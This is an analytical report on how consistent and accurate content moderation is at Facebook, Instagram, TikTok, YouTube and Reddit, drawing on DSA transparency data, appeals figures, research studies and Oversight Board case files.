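The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common template. The platforms reported accuracy and precision along with recall, which is the share of actual violations that a system catches.

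| Automated moderation, second half of 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software apparently missed nearly half of all violations, yet its accuracy still rounded to 100% because violations are rare. If 1% of posts on a platform broke the rules, a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. YouTube's recall, the share of violations its system caught, is so low that it probably reflects an unusual way of counting missed violations, especially since the company reported almost perfect recall for advertisements.

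TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that the company's "moderation systems" were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, up from 99.12%, but did not define accuracy or say whether the figure included human decisions. Six months later, the figure under the EU's template was 91.8%. A change in what TikTok was measuring seems a likelier explanation than a sudden drop in quality. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok also said that automated systems had acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed. The 97.6% matches the precision in the table, so it measures the performance of software.

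The law's requirement for accuracy figures applies to automated systems. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, describes the training, testing and auditing of human reviewers but gives no accuracy rate for them. Its only accuracy figure is an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. The rate for every language was above the combined rate, probably because the latter also covers other things, such as accounts. Meta warns that some decisions it reverses were not errors and that it never reverses some errors.

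Researchers cannot calculate a reliable human error rate from the EU's public database, in which platforms must record each moderation decision and the reasons for it, because the entries do not reliably separate human decisions from automated ones. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million of these entries. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual but made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers considered implausible. YouTube and Pinterest reported far more automation in their summaries than in the database.

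YouTube tests how accurately moderators apply new rules before it introduces them. According to a description on disinfocode.eu, it first gives draft enforcement guidelines to experienced moderators and asks them to tell violating material from acceptable material. If they do very well, it repeats the test with moderators who differ in background, language and experience, and may then revise the guidelines so that the larger group can interpret them accurately. Such tests could show which sentences in a rulebook cause disagreement, and the results would be very useful to outsiders if YouTube published them.

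### Appeals within the platforms

Since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems, according to the European Commission. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard added up the reports for that period in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* and found that platforms had reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints (39%). The total includes services other than social media, and Google Search alone recorded 17.8 million complaints.

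In the first half of 2025, EU users complained about 2.25 million removals of ordinary Facebook posts, and Meta restored 786,034 items, about 35%. The restoration rate varied widely by policy.

| Reason for removal (Facebook, EU) | Removals made by automation | Complaints | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
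| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| All removals | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

Percentages are calculated from Meta's counts. Some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods, so they are approximate.

Meta restored more than half of the contested nudity removals, which software had mostly made, but few of the posts in categories where people had made most of the removals, such as bullying and violence. People may be more accurate than software, or their errors may be harder to catch on review. A second reviewer can often see at once that a photo contains no nudity, but someone rechecking a bullying decision has the same guidance as the first reviewer and may repeat the same mistake. When the Indian news organisation appealed over its bus video, for example, the reviewer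 upheld a removal that Meta later called wrong. A low overturn rate may therefore mean that the original decisions were good or that the second reviewer repeated the first one's errors.

Users contest only some decisions. Complaints equalled about 9% of removals in the same period, and the users who complain are unlikely to be typical. Someone who has lost a post that matters to them has more reason to appeal than a spammer does. If wrongly treated users appeal more often, the overturn rate will overstate the overall error rate. But the figures leave out users who don't notice a removal or have given up on the process.

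People can also complain when Meta leaves up a post they have reported. Meta received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary Facebook posts and removed 190,252 items as a result, or just under 10%. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints, whether from people who had posted something or people who had reported it. Reports can be mistaken or malicious, so one would not expect the overturn rates for the two groups to match.

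When people report content as illegal under the DSA, Meta's reviewers handle the notices manually, but the company applies the original decision to any duplicates "to avoid conflicting decisions". This is sensible for users, but it also hides most disagreements. YouTube processed about 30% of its legal notices automatically in the same six months, according to the counts in Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

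### Decisions by outside bodies

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by early 2026 these bodies had reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving large platforms and overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved.

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking account of human rights where the policies refer to them. The platform's decision is compared with one made by the Centre's staff, not the platform's. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave posts up.

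The Centre found for the user in another 7,378 cases because the platform had not supplied the content. In these default decisions, which mostly concern suspended accounts, the Centre did not judge who was right. Counting them as mistakes would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

In these disputes, at least, platforms seem to have been too strict about restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, and too lenient about hate speech. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 decisions to remove posts under the rules on restricted goods, but upheld all 19 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported under those rules. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave posts up.

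Overturn rates for hate speech left online ranged from 58% on YouTube to 83% on TikTok. The disputes were not random samples, so these figures cannot be used to rank the platforms' reviewers. Three civil society organisations that campaign on hate speech and related issues submitted about half of the reviewed cases about posts left up. They chose the posts and presumably knew the rules well, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram around a single football match, and the Centre overturned Meta's decisions in all 20 it had reviewed.

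Some of the overturned decisions may not have been made by a person. Most of the disputes from digiQ, a Slovak organisation, concerned hate speech that had escaped automated filters or that the platform had never assessed. The platforms had also carried out only a handful of the Centre's more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases, and had rejected the rest or not replied. An overturned decision therefore shows that the Centre and the platform disagree about how to read the platform's rules, but it cannot show whether two of the platform's own reviewers would have disagreed.

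### The commissioned audits

Facebook paid for or set up several outside reviews of its moderation, with different aims. In 2018 it asked experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance to form the Data Transparency Advisory Group. The group's main task was to judge whether Facebook's published metrics were meaningful, and it also assessed the design of the company's weekly audits.

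The group concluded in 2019 that Facebook's metrics were reasonable, and compared prevalence to police estimates of how much crime occurs. Police also count victims and the offences that come to their attention, and the group wanted Facebook to publish equivalents. According to Facebook, the group's 15 recommendations included publishing figures for the accuracy of enforcement and for how often people disagreed with the company's decisions. Facebook added counts of appealed and restored content to its reports that year, but rejected a few of the recommendations as unfeasible. It did not publish global precision figures for another six years.

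The civil rights audit looked more closely at what reviewers did. Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington legislative office, led it and published reports in June 2019 and July 2020. The auditors were concerned about hate speech that stayed up and about reviewers removing posts that condemned it. In response, Facebook clarified its guidance on condemnation and began a trial in the United States in which some reviewers handled only hate speech, hoping that specializing would make them more accurate.

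In another trial, Facebook reviewers answered factual questions about a post, such as whether it contained an attack and whether it referred to a protected characteristic, before deciding whether it was hate speech. With the existing tool, they decided first and then answered questions about why. The idea was that reviewers who have already chosen "remove" may pick whatever answers justify it. Answering the questions first forces them to check each part of the rule, including the parts that might let the post stay up.

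The order could matter for consistency as well as accuracy. If two reviewers agree that a post mentions a religion but disagree about whether it contains an attack, the company knows which definition to rewrite. It would learn little from their verdicts alone. But the questions can also spread a mistake. Under the subset rule that Facebook used in 2017, reviewers who carefully checked every trait would all have left up an attack on black children. To find out whether the new order improves decisions, Facebook would need to give the same posts to comparable reviewers using each version of the tool, then compare both groups' decisions with an independently checked answer.

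The auditors also criticised Facebook's March 2019 ban on praise and support for white nationalism because in practice it covered only posts that used the term explicitly. They recommended extending it to posts that expressed the same ideology in other words. Reviewers would then have caught more of the content the policy targeted, but they would probably have disagreed more often because they would have had to recognise an ideology instead of a phrase.

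In their final report, the auditors called Facebook's approach to civil rights too reactive and piecemeal. They strongly objected to the company's decisions to leave up several posts by President Donald Trump, including one about protests in Minnesota that mentioned looting and shooting. According to the text that Facebook sent to Dutch officials, Zuckerberg had explained that the company read the post's reference to the National Guard as a warning about state action, which its rules allowed people to discuss. The auditors read the post as a threat of violence. Both sides had time to study the post and knew who had written it, so rushed review cannot explain their disagreement.

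The accounting firm EY carried out a narrower assessment, which Meta published in May 2022. EY examined the enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly, in all material respects, according to its own criteria. This gives some assurance that the published numbers follow from the company's stated methods, but it doesn't establish that each underlying label was correct under the rules. It also doesn't make metrics that combine the work of people and software any easier to interpret.

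### How CLARA estimates reviewers' errors

*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, short for Confidence of Labels and Raters, a system Facebook built that combines several reviewers' decisions on the same post to estimate how likely each decision is to be right. The paper, written by Facebook employees, calls human reviewers "inherently noisy and potentially biased decision-makers". Noise here means variation from vague guidelines, subjective judgement, or mistakes people make when tired or under pressure.

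To combine several reviews, CLARA estimates a "confusion matrix" for each reviewer, which is a table of how often the reviewer gives each answer when the true answer is "violating" and when it is "not violating". Two reviewers with the same overall accuracy can have very different tables, because one may remove too much and the other too little. A majority vote would instead treat every reviewer as equally reliable and every kind of mistake as equally likely.

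Suppose two moderators, Anna and Ben, review the same 1,000 posts, of which 100 are violations. Anna flags 95 of the violations and 180 harmless posts. Ben flags 70 of the violations and 18 harmless posts. A post Anna flags has about a 35% chance of being a violation, while one Ben flags has about an 80% chance. If both flag it and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to about 95%. A post flagged only by Anna should therefore get another review, but a company might accept Ben's flag alone when the consequences are minor.

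The true answers, meaning which posts are violations, are not known in advance, so CLARA has to estimate them together with the reviewers' error patterns and the overall share of violations. It uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible values for some of the unknowns while holding the others at their current values. A reviewer whose decisions usually fit the likely answers gains influence, which may change the likely answers and then the reviewers' influence again. CLARA produces a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no. It can also include scores from machine-learning models, which it treats as if they came from additional reviewers.

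Facebook used these probabilities to send a post to another reviewer whenever confidence in the decision was below a set threshold. A higher threshold made decisions more accurate but required more reviews. In actual use, this approach required up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. Nguyen and colleagues also illustrated the method with a curve showing how accuracy improves with more reviews, but both the mistakes and the correct answers behind it were simulated, so it does not show how accurate Facebook's reviewers were.

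The 20% saving doesn't measure disagreement either, because it depends on how confident Facebook wanted to be and how many people would otherwise have voted. A system that skips unnecessary reviews also collects most of its second opinions on difficult posts, so the raw share of conflicting answers would overstate disagreement on ordinary ones. CLARA does show that by 2020 Facebook could estimate how reliable individual reviewers were and in which direction they tended to err, but the company published none of those estimates for its workforce.

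*CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system's estimates of violation rates stayed accurate when reviewer quality changed. Meta's published prevalence figures nonetheless moved with reviewer training in 2025. Meta may have used a different method for those figures, or the training may have changed how all reviewers understood the rule, which CLARA could not easily distinguish from a real change in the posts. CLARA would have trouble with any error that reviewers share, because it would generally treat a unanimous answer as correct unless a machine-learning score pointed the other way. Nguyen and colleagues had already noticed a related problem, that people often make mistakes on the same difficult items, and were working on a version that accounted for each post's difficulty.

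## Outside tests and public moderation logs

Company figures seldom show whether two people judging the same post reach the same decision. Outsiders have looked for evidence by reporting posts themselves, giving deleted posts to new judges, reading the few public moderation logs, and asking moderators to repeat each other's work.

### Reporting posts to Facebook

In 2017 ProPublica asked readers for examples of how Facebook applied its hate speech rules and received more than 900 posts. One reader, Holly West, had reported an image with a caption saying that the only good Muslim was a dead one. Facebook replied that it had looked at the photo and found it broke no specific rule. It had removed a one-line comment calling for death to Muslims after users repeatedly reported it. Both posts broke the same rule, and Facebook took down the image after ProPublica asked about it.

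This is a clear example of inconsistent decisions on similar posts, but the posts differed in ways that may have mattered. A hurried reviewer might judge an image by the picture and miss the words. Repeated reports may also have given the comment more chances to reach someone who would remove it. An activist group called Double Standards reported offensive posts en masse, hoping to reach a sympathetic reviewer. Facebook, however, said that it recognised duplicate reports and limited how often it reviewed a single post.

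In December 2017 ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 of the posts. The company admitted 22 mistakes, defended 19 rulings and said it didn't have enough information to answer on 2. It said the other 6 had broken its rules, but reviewers had never judged them because users had not reported them correctly or their authors had deleted them. The table combines these totals with Facebook's original decisions, counted from ProPublica's list of all 49 items.

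| Facebook's answer | Post had stayed up | Facebook had removed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted a mistake | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Defended its ruling | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Broke the rules but never judged | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Not enough information | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 11 | 49 |

Facebook published its own count the same week. Justin Osofsky, who ran the company's global operations, wrote in *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate* that 28 of the items broke the rules and that Facebook stood by its decision to keep up the remaining 19. He evidently reached 28 by adding the 22 mistakes to the 6 posts that nobody had judged. But four of the mistakes were harmless posts that Facebook had wrongly removed, and five of the 19 decisions it defended were removals. By Facebook's own answers, 29 posts broke the rules and 18 did not. The totals are similar because the two errors nearly cancel out.

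Facebook explained 41 rulings that ProPublica had raised and admitted that 22 of them, or 54%, were wrong. Readers had sent in posts they thought Facebook had misjudged, and ProPublica chose which ones to raise, so the 54% doesn't measure how often reviewers made mistakes overall. If reviewers judged 100,000 posts, they would make 1,000 mistakes at a 1% error rate and 20,000 at a 20% rate, and readers could easily find 22 in either case. For comparison, Facebook was deleting about 66,000 posts a week that had been reported as hate speech.

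Some posts that looked alike to readers differed under the rules. Facebook allowed attacks on a religion but not on its members, and gave public figures less protection than other people. It defended several rulings on these grounds. Not every mistake Facebook admitted was a reviewer's error. In one case, a user had reported a whole page instead of the offending post on it.

NPR had run a similar test a year earlier. Its journalists reported nearly 200 posts that attacked black or white people, and Facebook changed its position in dozens of cases, sometimes after a second report through the ordinary system and sometimes only after NPR contacted headquarters. The changes after a second ordinary report are close to direct evidence that reviewers disagreed, since two people had probably judged the same post under the same rules. However, NPR did not count these cases separately, and it had chosen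 posts that were likely to be difficult.

NPR also asked two experienced news editors, who had not seen Facebook's internal guidance, what they would do with some of the posts. Both guessed that two posts containing racial slurs were acceptable, but Facebook removed them. Both would have taken down a picture of a noose beside a racist sign, but Facebook kept it because it showed no victim.

### Ten judges for every deleted post

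The journalists relied on Facebook to say which decisions were wrong. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked other people to judge posts that Facebook had deleted.

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Arab users accused Facebook of deleting posts that supported the Palestinians. Researchers invited users to submit their deleted posts and received 588 responses in two weeks, of which 448 were complete enough to use. About 82% concerned the conflict. The researchers then recruited 106 people from Arab countries through a crowdsourcing site and had ten of them judge each post.

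The judges worked from an Arabic summary of Facebook's community standards, which listed 24 types of violation. They did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had deleted them. The researchers mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of any judge who got more than a fifth of them wrong. After applying the standards, each judge gave a personal opinion on whether the post should be removed.

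| | Under Facebook's standards | Personal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements against the post | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Posts that at least 7 of 10 judges were against | 147 | 72 |
| Posts that at least 7 of 10 judges would keep | 236 | 278 |
| Posts with a closer split | 65 | 98 |
| Kappa | 0.522 | 0.366 |

The higher kappa suggests that written standards made the judges more consistent, but raw agreement probably differed little. If the researchers calculated kappa from the yes-or-no answers, two judges picked at random would have disagreed about 23% of the time under the standards and 26% of the time when giving their own opinions. The judges leaned more heavily towards keeping posts when giving their own opinions, so more of their agreement there would have been due to chance. The same people also answered both questions about each post, so their first answer may have influenced their second.

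Facebook had removed all 448 posts, so 59.4% of the judgements contradicted its decision. For 125 posts, none of the ten judges found any violation. The judges tended to agree with Facebook about hate speech, including hate speech against Jews and Israelis, but not about posts that supported Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups. This pattern looks more like a disagreement over what counts as support for a dangerous organisation than like carelessness by Facebook's reviewers.

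One deleted post, for example, asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The judges considered it a harmless prayer for the dead. Facebook prohibited praise of people involved in terrorism, and its reviewers or software may have treated the prayer as praise. The judges had only a summary of the public standards, so they could not have known how Facebook's internal guidance dealt with such prayers. Magdy and colleagues also had no judges from outside the Arab world, so they could not tell whether the disagreement was cultural or whether most users would read the rules differently from Facebook.

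The 59.4% is not an error rate for Arabic moderation either. The invitation spread from one researcher's Facebook account, and 93% of respondents considered Facebook "highly biased". They could submit only posts that Facebook had deleted, so the sample contains no violations that Facebook missed. The disagreement among the judges is more informative, because it shows that even people from the same region who don't have to decide within seconds often read a short set of rules differently.

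### Disputes in Reddit's public logs

Volunteers run Reddit's communities, called subreddits, some of which publish a log of every removal and approval. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.3 million of these actions in 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022.

Each case consisted of all the actions taken on one comment. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposite actions. The moderators included bots, programs that act automatically, for instance by removing any comment that contains a banned word. Bots took 44% of all the actions.

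According to the paper, one in seven cases was disputed, but this figure is actually the share of actions that belonged to disputed cases (578,251 of 4,272,178, or 13.54%). Each disputed case includes at least two actions, so there were at most about 289,000 disputed cases. The log covers about 3.7 million comments, so moderators disputed at most about 8% of comments, or one in thirteen.

The paper's other percentages have different denominators again.

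| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 13.54% belonged to disputed cases | All logged actions |
| 46% belonged to disputes involving a bot | Actions in disputed cases |
| 87% started with a bot and ended with a person | Sequences of actions in disputes |
| 8% started and ended with a person | Sequences of actions in disputes |
| 95% were removals | First actions taken by bots in disputes |

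Most disputes therefore seem to be people correcting software. In one case, a bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A volunteer who restores such a comment isn't disagreeing with anyone about what the rule means.

The figures for disputes between people are hard to reconcile. Disputes without bots contain 54% of the actions in disputed cases, but only 8% of sequences start and end with a person. If both figures describe the same disputes, those without bots must have averaged at least 27 actions each, which seems unlikely. Perhaps the sequences cover only some of the disputes. Disputes involving only people make up about 7% of the actions in the log, but going by sequences, disputes that started and ended with a person affected at most 0.6% of comments.

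Some reversals may not be disagreements. About 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had acted on an entire discussion. If one moderator hides a discussion until people calm down and another later restores it, every comment in it could count as disputed. Moderators are also more likely to review a decision again if someone has complained about it, which would make disputes more common among the comments they revisit.

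On the other hand, a comment that only one moderator reviewed cannot appear as disputed, even if many colleagues would have decided differently. With 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments, at least 84% of the comments must have received just one. Moderators may also settle a difficult case in a private chat before anyone acts, and the log records only the outcome. The rate of visible disputes could therefore be well above or below the rate at which moderators would disagree if they judged the same comments separately.

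The log is better evidence of which rules lead to disputes. Moderators or bots gave an interpretable reason for about 594,000 comments. Trolling accounted for nearly 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit enter another to disrupt it, were also more common among disputed cases. Formatting rules caused few disputes. Moderators can check whether a title is too long, but to identify trolling they have to guess whether a provocative comment is sincere.

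Alipour and colleagues also examined 11,587 pairs of decisions in which one moderator reversed another. The moderator who acted second had served an average of 51 days longer, and the researchers concluded that experts were correcting less experienced colleagues. This may be true, but 51 days is a small difference among moderators whose start dates span 13 years, and the researchers could find start dates for only 60% of the people in the log. New moderators may also hesitate to overrule senior ones, even when they think the senior moderator is wrong. The researchers treated the last action as correct, so they could not distinguish expertise from authority.

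The same assumption affects its test of language models. The researchers gave six models a subreddit's description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They compared the answers with the moderators' last action on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. They scored the models by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights performance on approvals and removals equally. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a set evenly split between approvals and removals.

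The models scored between 0.39 and 0.52 on disputes between people, and between 0.58 and 0.61 on undisputed cases that only people had handled. They scored almost as well on disputes involving bots, at 0.56 to 0.60, perhaps because many of these were obvious mistakes by a word filter. Undisputed cases involving bots were about as hard for them as disputes between people. Whether moderators had disputed a case was therefore a poor guide to how hard the models would find it.

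The published paper's abstract calls further work on improving the models for such cases "unpromising". The results do not justify such a strong conclusion. None of the six models was its developer's most capable, and they were given each comment without the surrounding conversation, which moderators could read. The researchers' separate measure of difficulty also used only the comment's text. And if two moderators reached opposite conclusions for good reasons, a model that agreed with the first would score lower only because the second had acted last.

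### Asking moderators to judge the same comments

A better test is to give several moderators the same comments and compare their answers. In *Venire* (2024), Koshy, Choi and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagreed.

In *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse* (2019), Lucas, Alm and Bailey surveyed moderators and had them judge forum comments. The work grew out of research on Reddit's science community, where moderators enforce a high standard of scientific discussion. Two moderators judged each of 222 comments and disagreed on 23%, with a kappa of 0.46.

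The other study was on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, recruited 4 of the subreddit's 19 moderators and had two of them judge each of 134 comments. *Venire* gives the rate of disagreement between the two as 13%, but as 16% in its introduction.

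These are probably the closest measurements of reviewer disagreement in the outside evidence, but the samples are small. Even with random sampling, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The r/ChangeMyView researchers deliberately included different kinds of comment, such as ones users had reported but moderators had kept, and ones moderators had removed without a report, so the 13% applies to this mixture and not to the subreddit's normal workload.

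Moderators differed more from the original outcomes than from each other. Across the two studies, 26% and 28% of their answers contradicted the original outcome. Some of those outcomes were not decisions, because a comment that nobody reported could stay up without a moderator seeing it. In other cases, the original moderator may have known something about the user or conversation that the test left out.

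In an older study of the technology site Slashdot, moderators who reviewed one another's decisions called 92% of them fair, according to Koshy and colleagues. This was an easier test than in the other two studies, where moderators gave their own decisions. A moderator who would have removed a comment may still consider it fair that a colleague kept it. Seeing the colleague's decision first may also influence the answer.

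### Sending likely disputes to a panel

If every post went to three people, a single unusual judgement would matter less, but moderators would have far more work. Venire, an experimental tool for Reddit, tries to pick out the posts for which extra opinions would help.

The system uses a language model trained on past decisions to predict how each member of a team would judge a new comment. From these predictions, it estimates the majority's view and the chance that two members would disagree. It recommends a panel when a dispute is likely, and moderators can also start one themselves. Panel members vote without seeing their colleagues' votes, and the majority decides.

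Koshy and colleagues simulated this process with existing judgements. One moderator made the first decision, and the system sent some cases to a second moderator and, if the two disagreed, to a third. The researchers counted an outcome as consistent if it matched the majority of the comment's raters. On a large set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of cases to panels worked about as well as sending all of them.

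The toxicity ratings were an easy test for the system because it could learn from several people's opinions of the same comment, while a real moderation log usually has only one. For a more realistic trial, the researchers asked 34 paid online workers to apply r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, with a single judgement for each training comment. This time, about 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve nearly the same consistency as sending every case to one. The model was 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people, about the same as the workers when they made the same prediction.

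The system gained more by sending panels the comments where the first moderator's decision conflicted with the predicted majority than by sending them the most divisive comments. If nine of ten moderators would keep a comment and the tenth happens to remove it, two more opinions will usually correct the result. When a team is split almost evenly, an extra vote is nearly as likely to come from one side as the other, so it does little to make the outcome predictable.

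A panel can correct an unusual decision but not an error most of its members share. The simulations defined the majority decision as correct. Facebook's CLARA has a similar weakness.

The researchers also interviewed eight moderators. Five thought disagreements were relatively rare in their communities, which some attributed to small teams or simple rules. One moderator, from r/ChangeMyView, pointed out that colleagues seldom even know about each other's decisions. Another said that building consensus was not always worth the effort, and a third worried that a post could be out of date by the time a panel finished reviewing it. When six moderators tried Venire on real comments, they mostly started panels for borderline cases or when they disagreed with the model. They were pretending to be new members of another subreddit's team, so the trial cannot show whether busy volunteers would keep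 using Venire.

### Volunteers and paid reviewers

Volunteers on Reddit and contract reviewers at Meta do similar work under very different conditions.

| | Reddit volunteers | Meta's contract reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Usually the moderators themselves, alongside Reddit's general rules | Policy staff at Meta |
| Which posts they judge | They choose from a queue | The system assigns posts |
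| Help with a hard case | They can ask the team, often in a group chat | They consult written guidance or escalate |
| Checks on their decisions | Mostly informal | Audits and accuracy scores |

Volunteers have some advantages. They know their community, and because they choose their cases, they can leave a confusing comment for a colleague who feels more certain.

In other respects, paid reviewers should be more consistent, since Meta trains them and gives them detailed definitions. Training for volunteers varies widely. The *Venire* paper describes an earlier study in which one moderator had simply been told to do whatever would make the community better. Volunteers also have less reason to follow a rule's exact wording, since nobody scores their decisions against an auditor's.

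Reddit logs and Meta's accuracy scores also capture disagreement differently. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the team tries to support its members' decisions even when others might disagree, so volunteers may leave in place a decision they would not have made, and a Reddit log can miss the disagreement. Meta's accuracy scores can count a moderator's reasonable difference of opinion with an auditor as a mistake.

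Small teams enforcing their own rules disagree on 13% or 23% of comments, but thousands of contractors don't necessarily disagree on more, because the contractors' queues also contain plenty of obvious spam and nudity, on which almost anyone would agree. Only a test that gave both groups the same posts and the same rules could show which is more consistent.

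## Oversight Board case files

The tests in which two moderators judged the same comments involved volunteers on Reddit. The closest public equivalent for Meta's reviewers comes from the Oversight Board, which can ask the company how many people reviewed a post, in what order, and what they decided.

Users can go to the Board after losing an appeal to Meta, whether the company removed their post or left up one they had reported. Meta can also refer cases itself. The Board chooses cases that raise wider problems, often in areas it has made a priority, such as elections or hate speech against marginalised groups. It sends Meta a shortlist so the company can check whether the cases are legally eligible, and Meta sometimes reverses its decision at that stage. A panel of five members then prepares a ruling for the whole Board to vote on. Meta must obey the ruling on the post, but it can reject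 recommendations about its rules and procedures.

An Oversight Board decision traces how Meta handled a single post, whereas company error rates combine millions of moderation decisions. The Board's decision usually sets out the public rule, parts of the internal guidance and Meta's explanation of what went wrong.

### Five reviews of one Arabic post

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture published a post with several images, each showing an Arabic word used to insult effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said the user did not condone the words and wanted to reclaim them. Meta banned slurs but made exceptions for people who used them in an empowering way or quoted them to condemn them.

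The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) traces five reviews of the post, each by a different person. All five were fluent in Arabic.

| Review | What prompted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report for adult nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| 2 | A report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The user's appeal | Restored |
| 4 | A report for hate speech | Removed as hate speech |
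| 5 | The user's second appeal | Removal upheld |

Five reviewers form ten pairs. The two who kept the post make one agreeing pair and the three who removed it make three, so four of the ten pairs agree. This is the lowest possible agreement when five people choose between two answers.

The reports named different violations, so the reviewers were not all answering quite the same question. The first may have stopped after finding no nudity. But the second, who also had a report about sexual content, noticed the slurs. The third and fifth both decided appeals against removals for hate speech and reached opposite conclusions. The wording of the reports can therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

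Meta told the Board that it "did not speculate" about the causes, because its reviewers do not record their reasons, but said that the removals were based on the images of two words. Perhaps some reviewers only matched those words to Meta's slur list, while others also read the caption and applied an exception. If so, Meta could have reduced the disagreement by requiring reviewers to read the caption before deciding. If they all read the caption but disagreed about what counts as reclaiming a slur, Meta would have needed a clearer definition instead.

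The Board suspected that the guidance was part of the problem. Meta provided its internal guidance only in English, to "ensure standardized global enforcement", and pointed out that all its reviewers were fluent in English. The Board replied that the guidance often relied on English sentence structures that might not apply in Arabic. A single text at least avoids differences between translations.

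Meta also keeps separate slur lists for different markets, which it defines by country and language or dialect. Software sends posts to a market based on signals such as location and dialect. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the words from its Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa. Two reviewers working from different lists could now decide differently about the same word while both following their instructions.

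Meta restored the post to Instagram before the Board formally selected the case, but only because an employee happened to flag it to an internal team, which found no violation. Such corrections favour posts that Meta's staff are likely to see. The Board thought that posts in other languages, or by groups with few members working at Meta, were much less likely to be restored.

### Forty decisions on a Croatian cartoon

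In December 2021 a Facebook page that described itself as a Croatian news portal posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon about the Pied Piper. In this version, rats took over the Croatian city of Knin, then a piper led them into a tractor and they "disappeared forever from these lands". Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war that followed Croatia's declaration of independence in 1991. Croatian forces retook it in 1995, and some of the Serbs who fled left on tractors. The video does not name Serbs, but comments on the post showed that viewers understood the rats to represent them.

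Users reported the video 397 times. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon*, Croatian-speaking reviewers decided about 40 times that it did not break the rules, and nobody escalated it. The Board sometimes refers to 40 moderators, but Meta was counting decisions, so some reviewers may have judged the video more than once.

The 40 decisions were perfectly consistent by the measure used for the Arabic post, since all 780 possible pairs agree. Yet Meta eventually concluded that all 40 were wrong, which is an unusually large shared error. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because if each reviewer had independently had even a 10% chance of finding a violation, all 40 would have missed it only about 1.5% of the time. The reviewers probably read the rule the same way, as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats.

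Meta's policy specialists initially read it that way too. When the Board took the case in January 2022, the specialists decided that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter, and removed it. While drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had broken the letter as well. The policy banned comparing people to animals "in written or visual form" on the basis of their ethnicity. It had no rule on whether an attack counted if the viewer had to work out which group it targeted.

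It is hard to blame the reviewers for their verdicts. Meta had told them to apply the policy as written and not to assess intent. Specialists with far more time first thought its wording did not cover the video, and a reviewer following the instructions could reasonably have thought the same.

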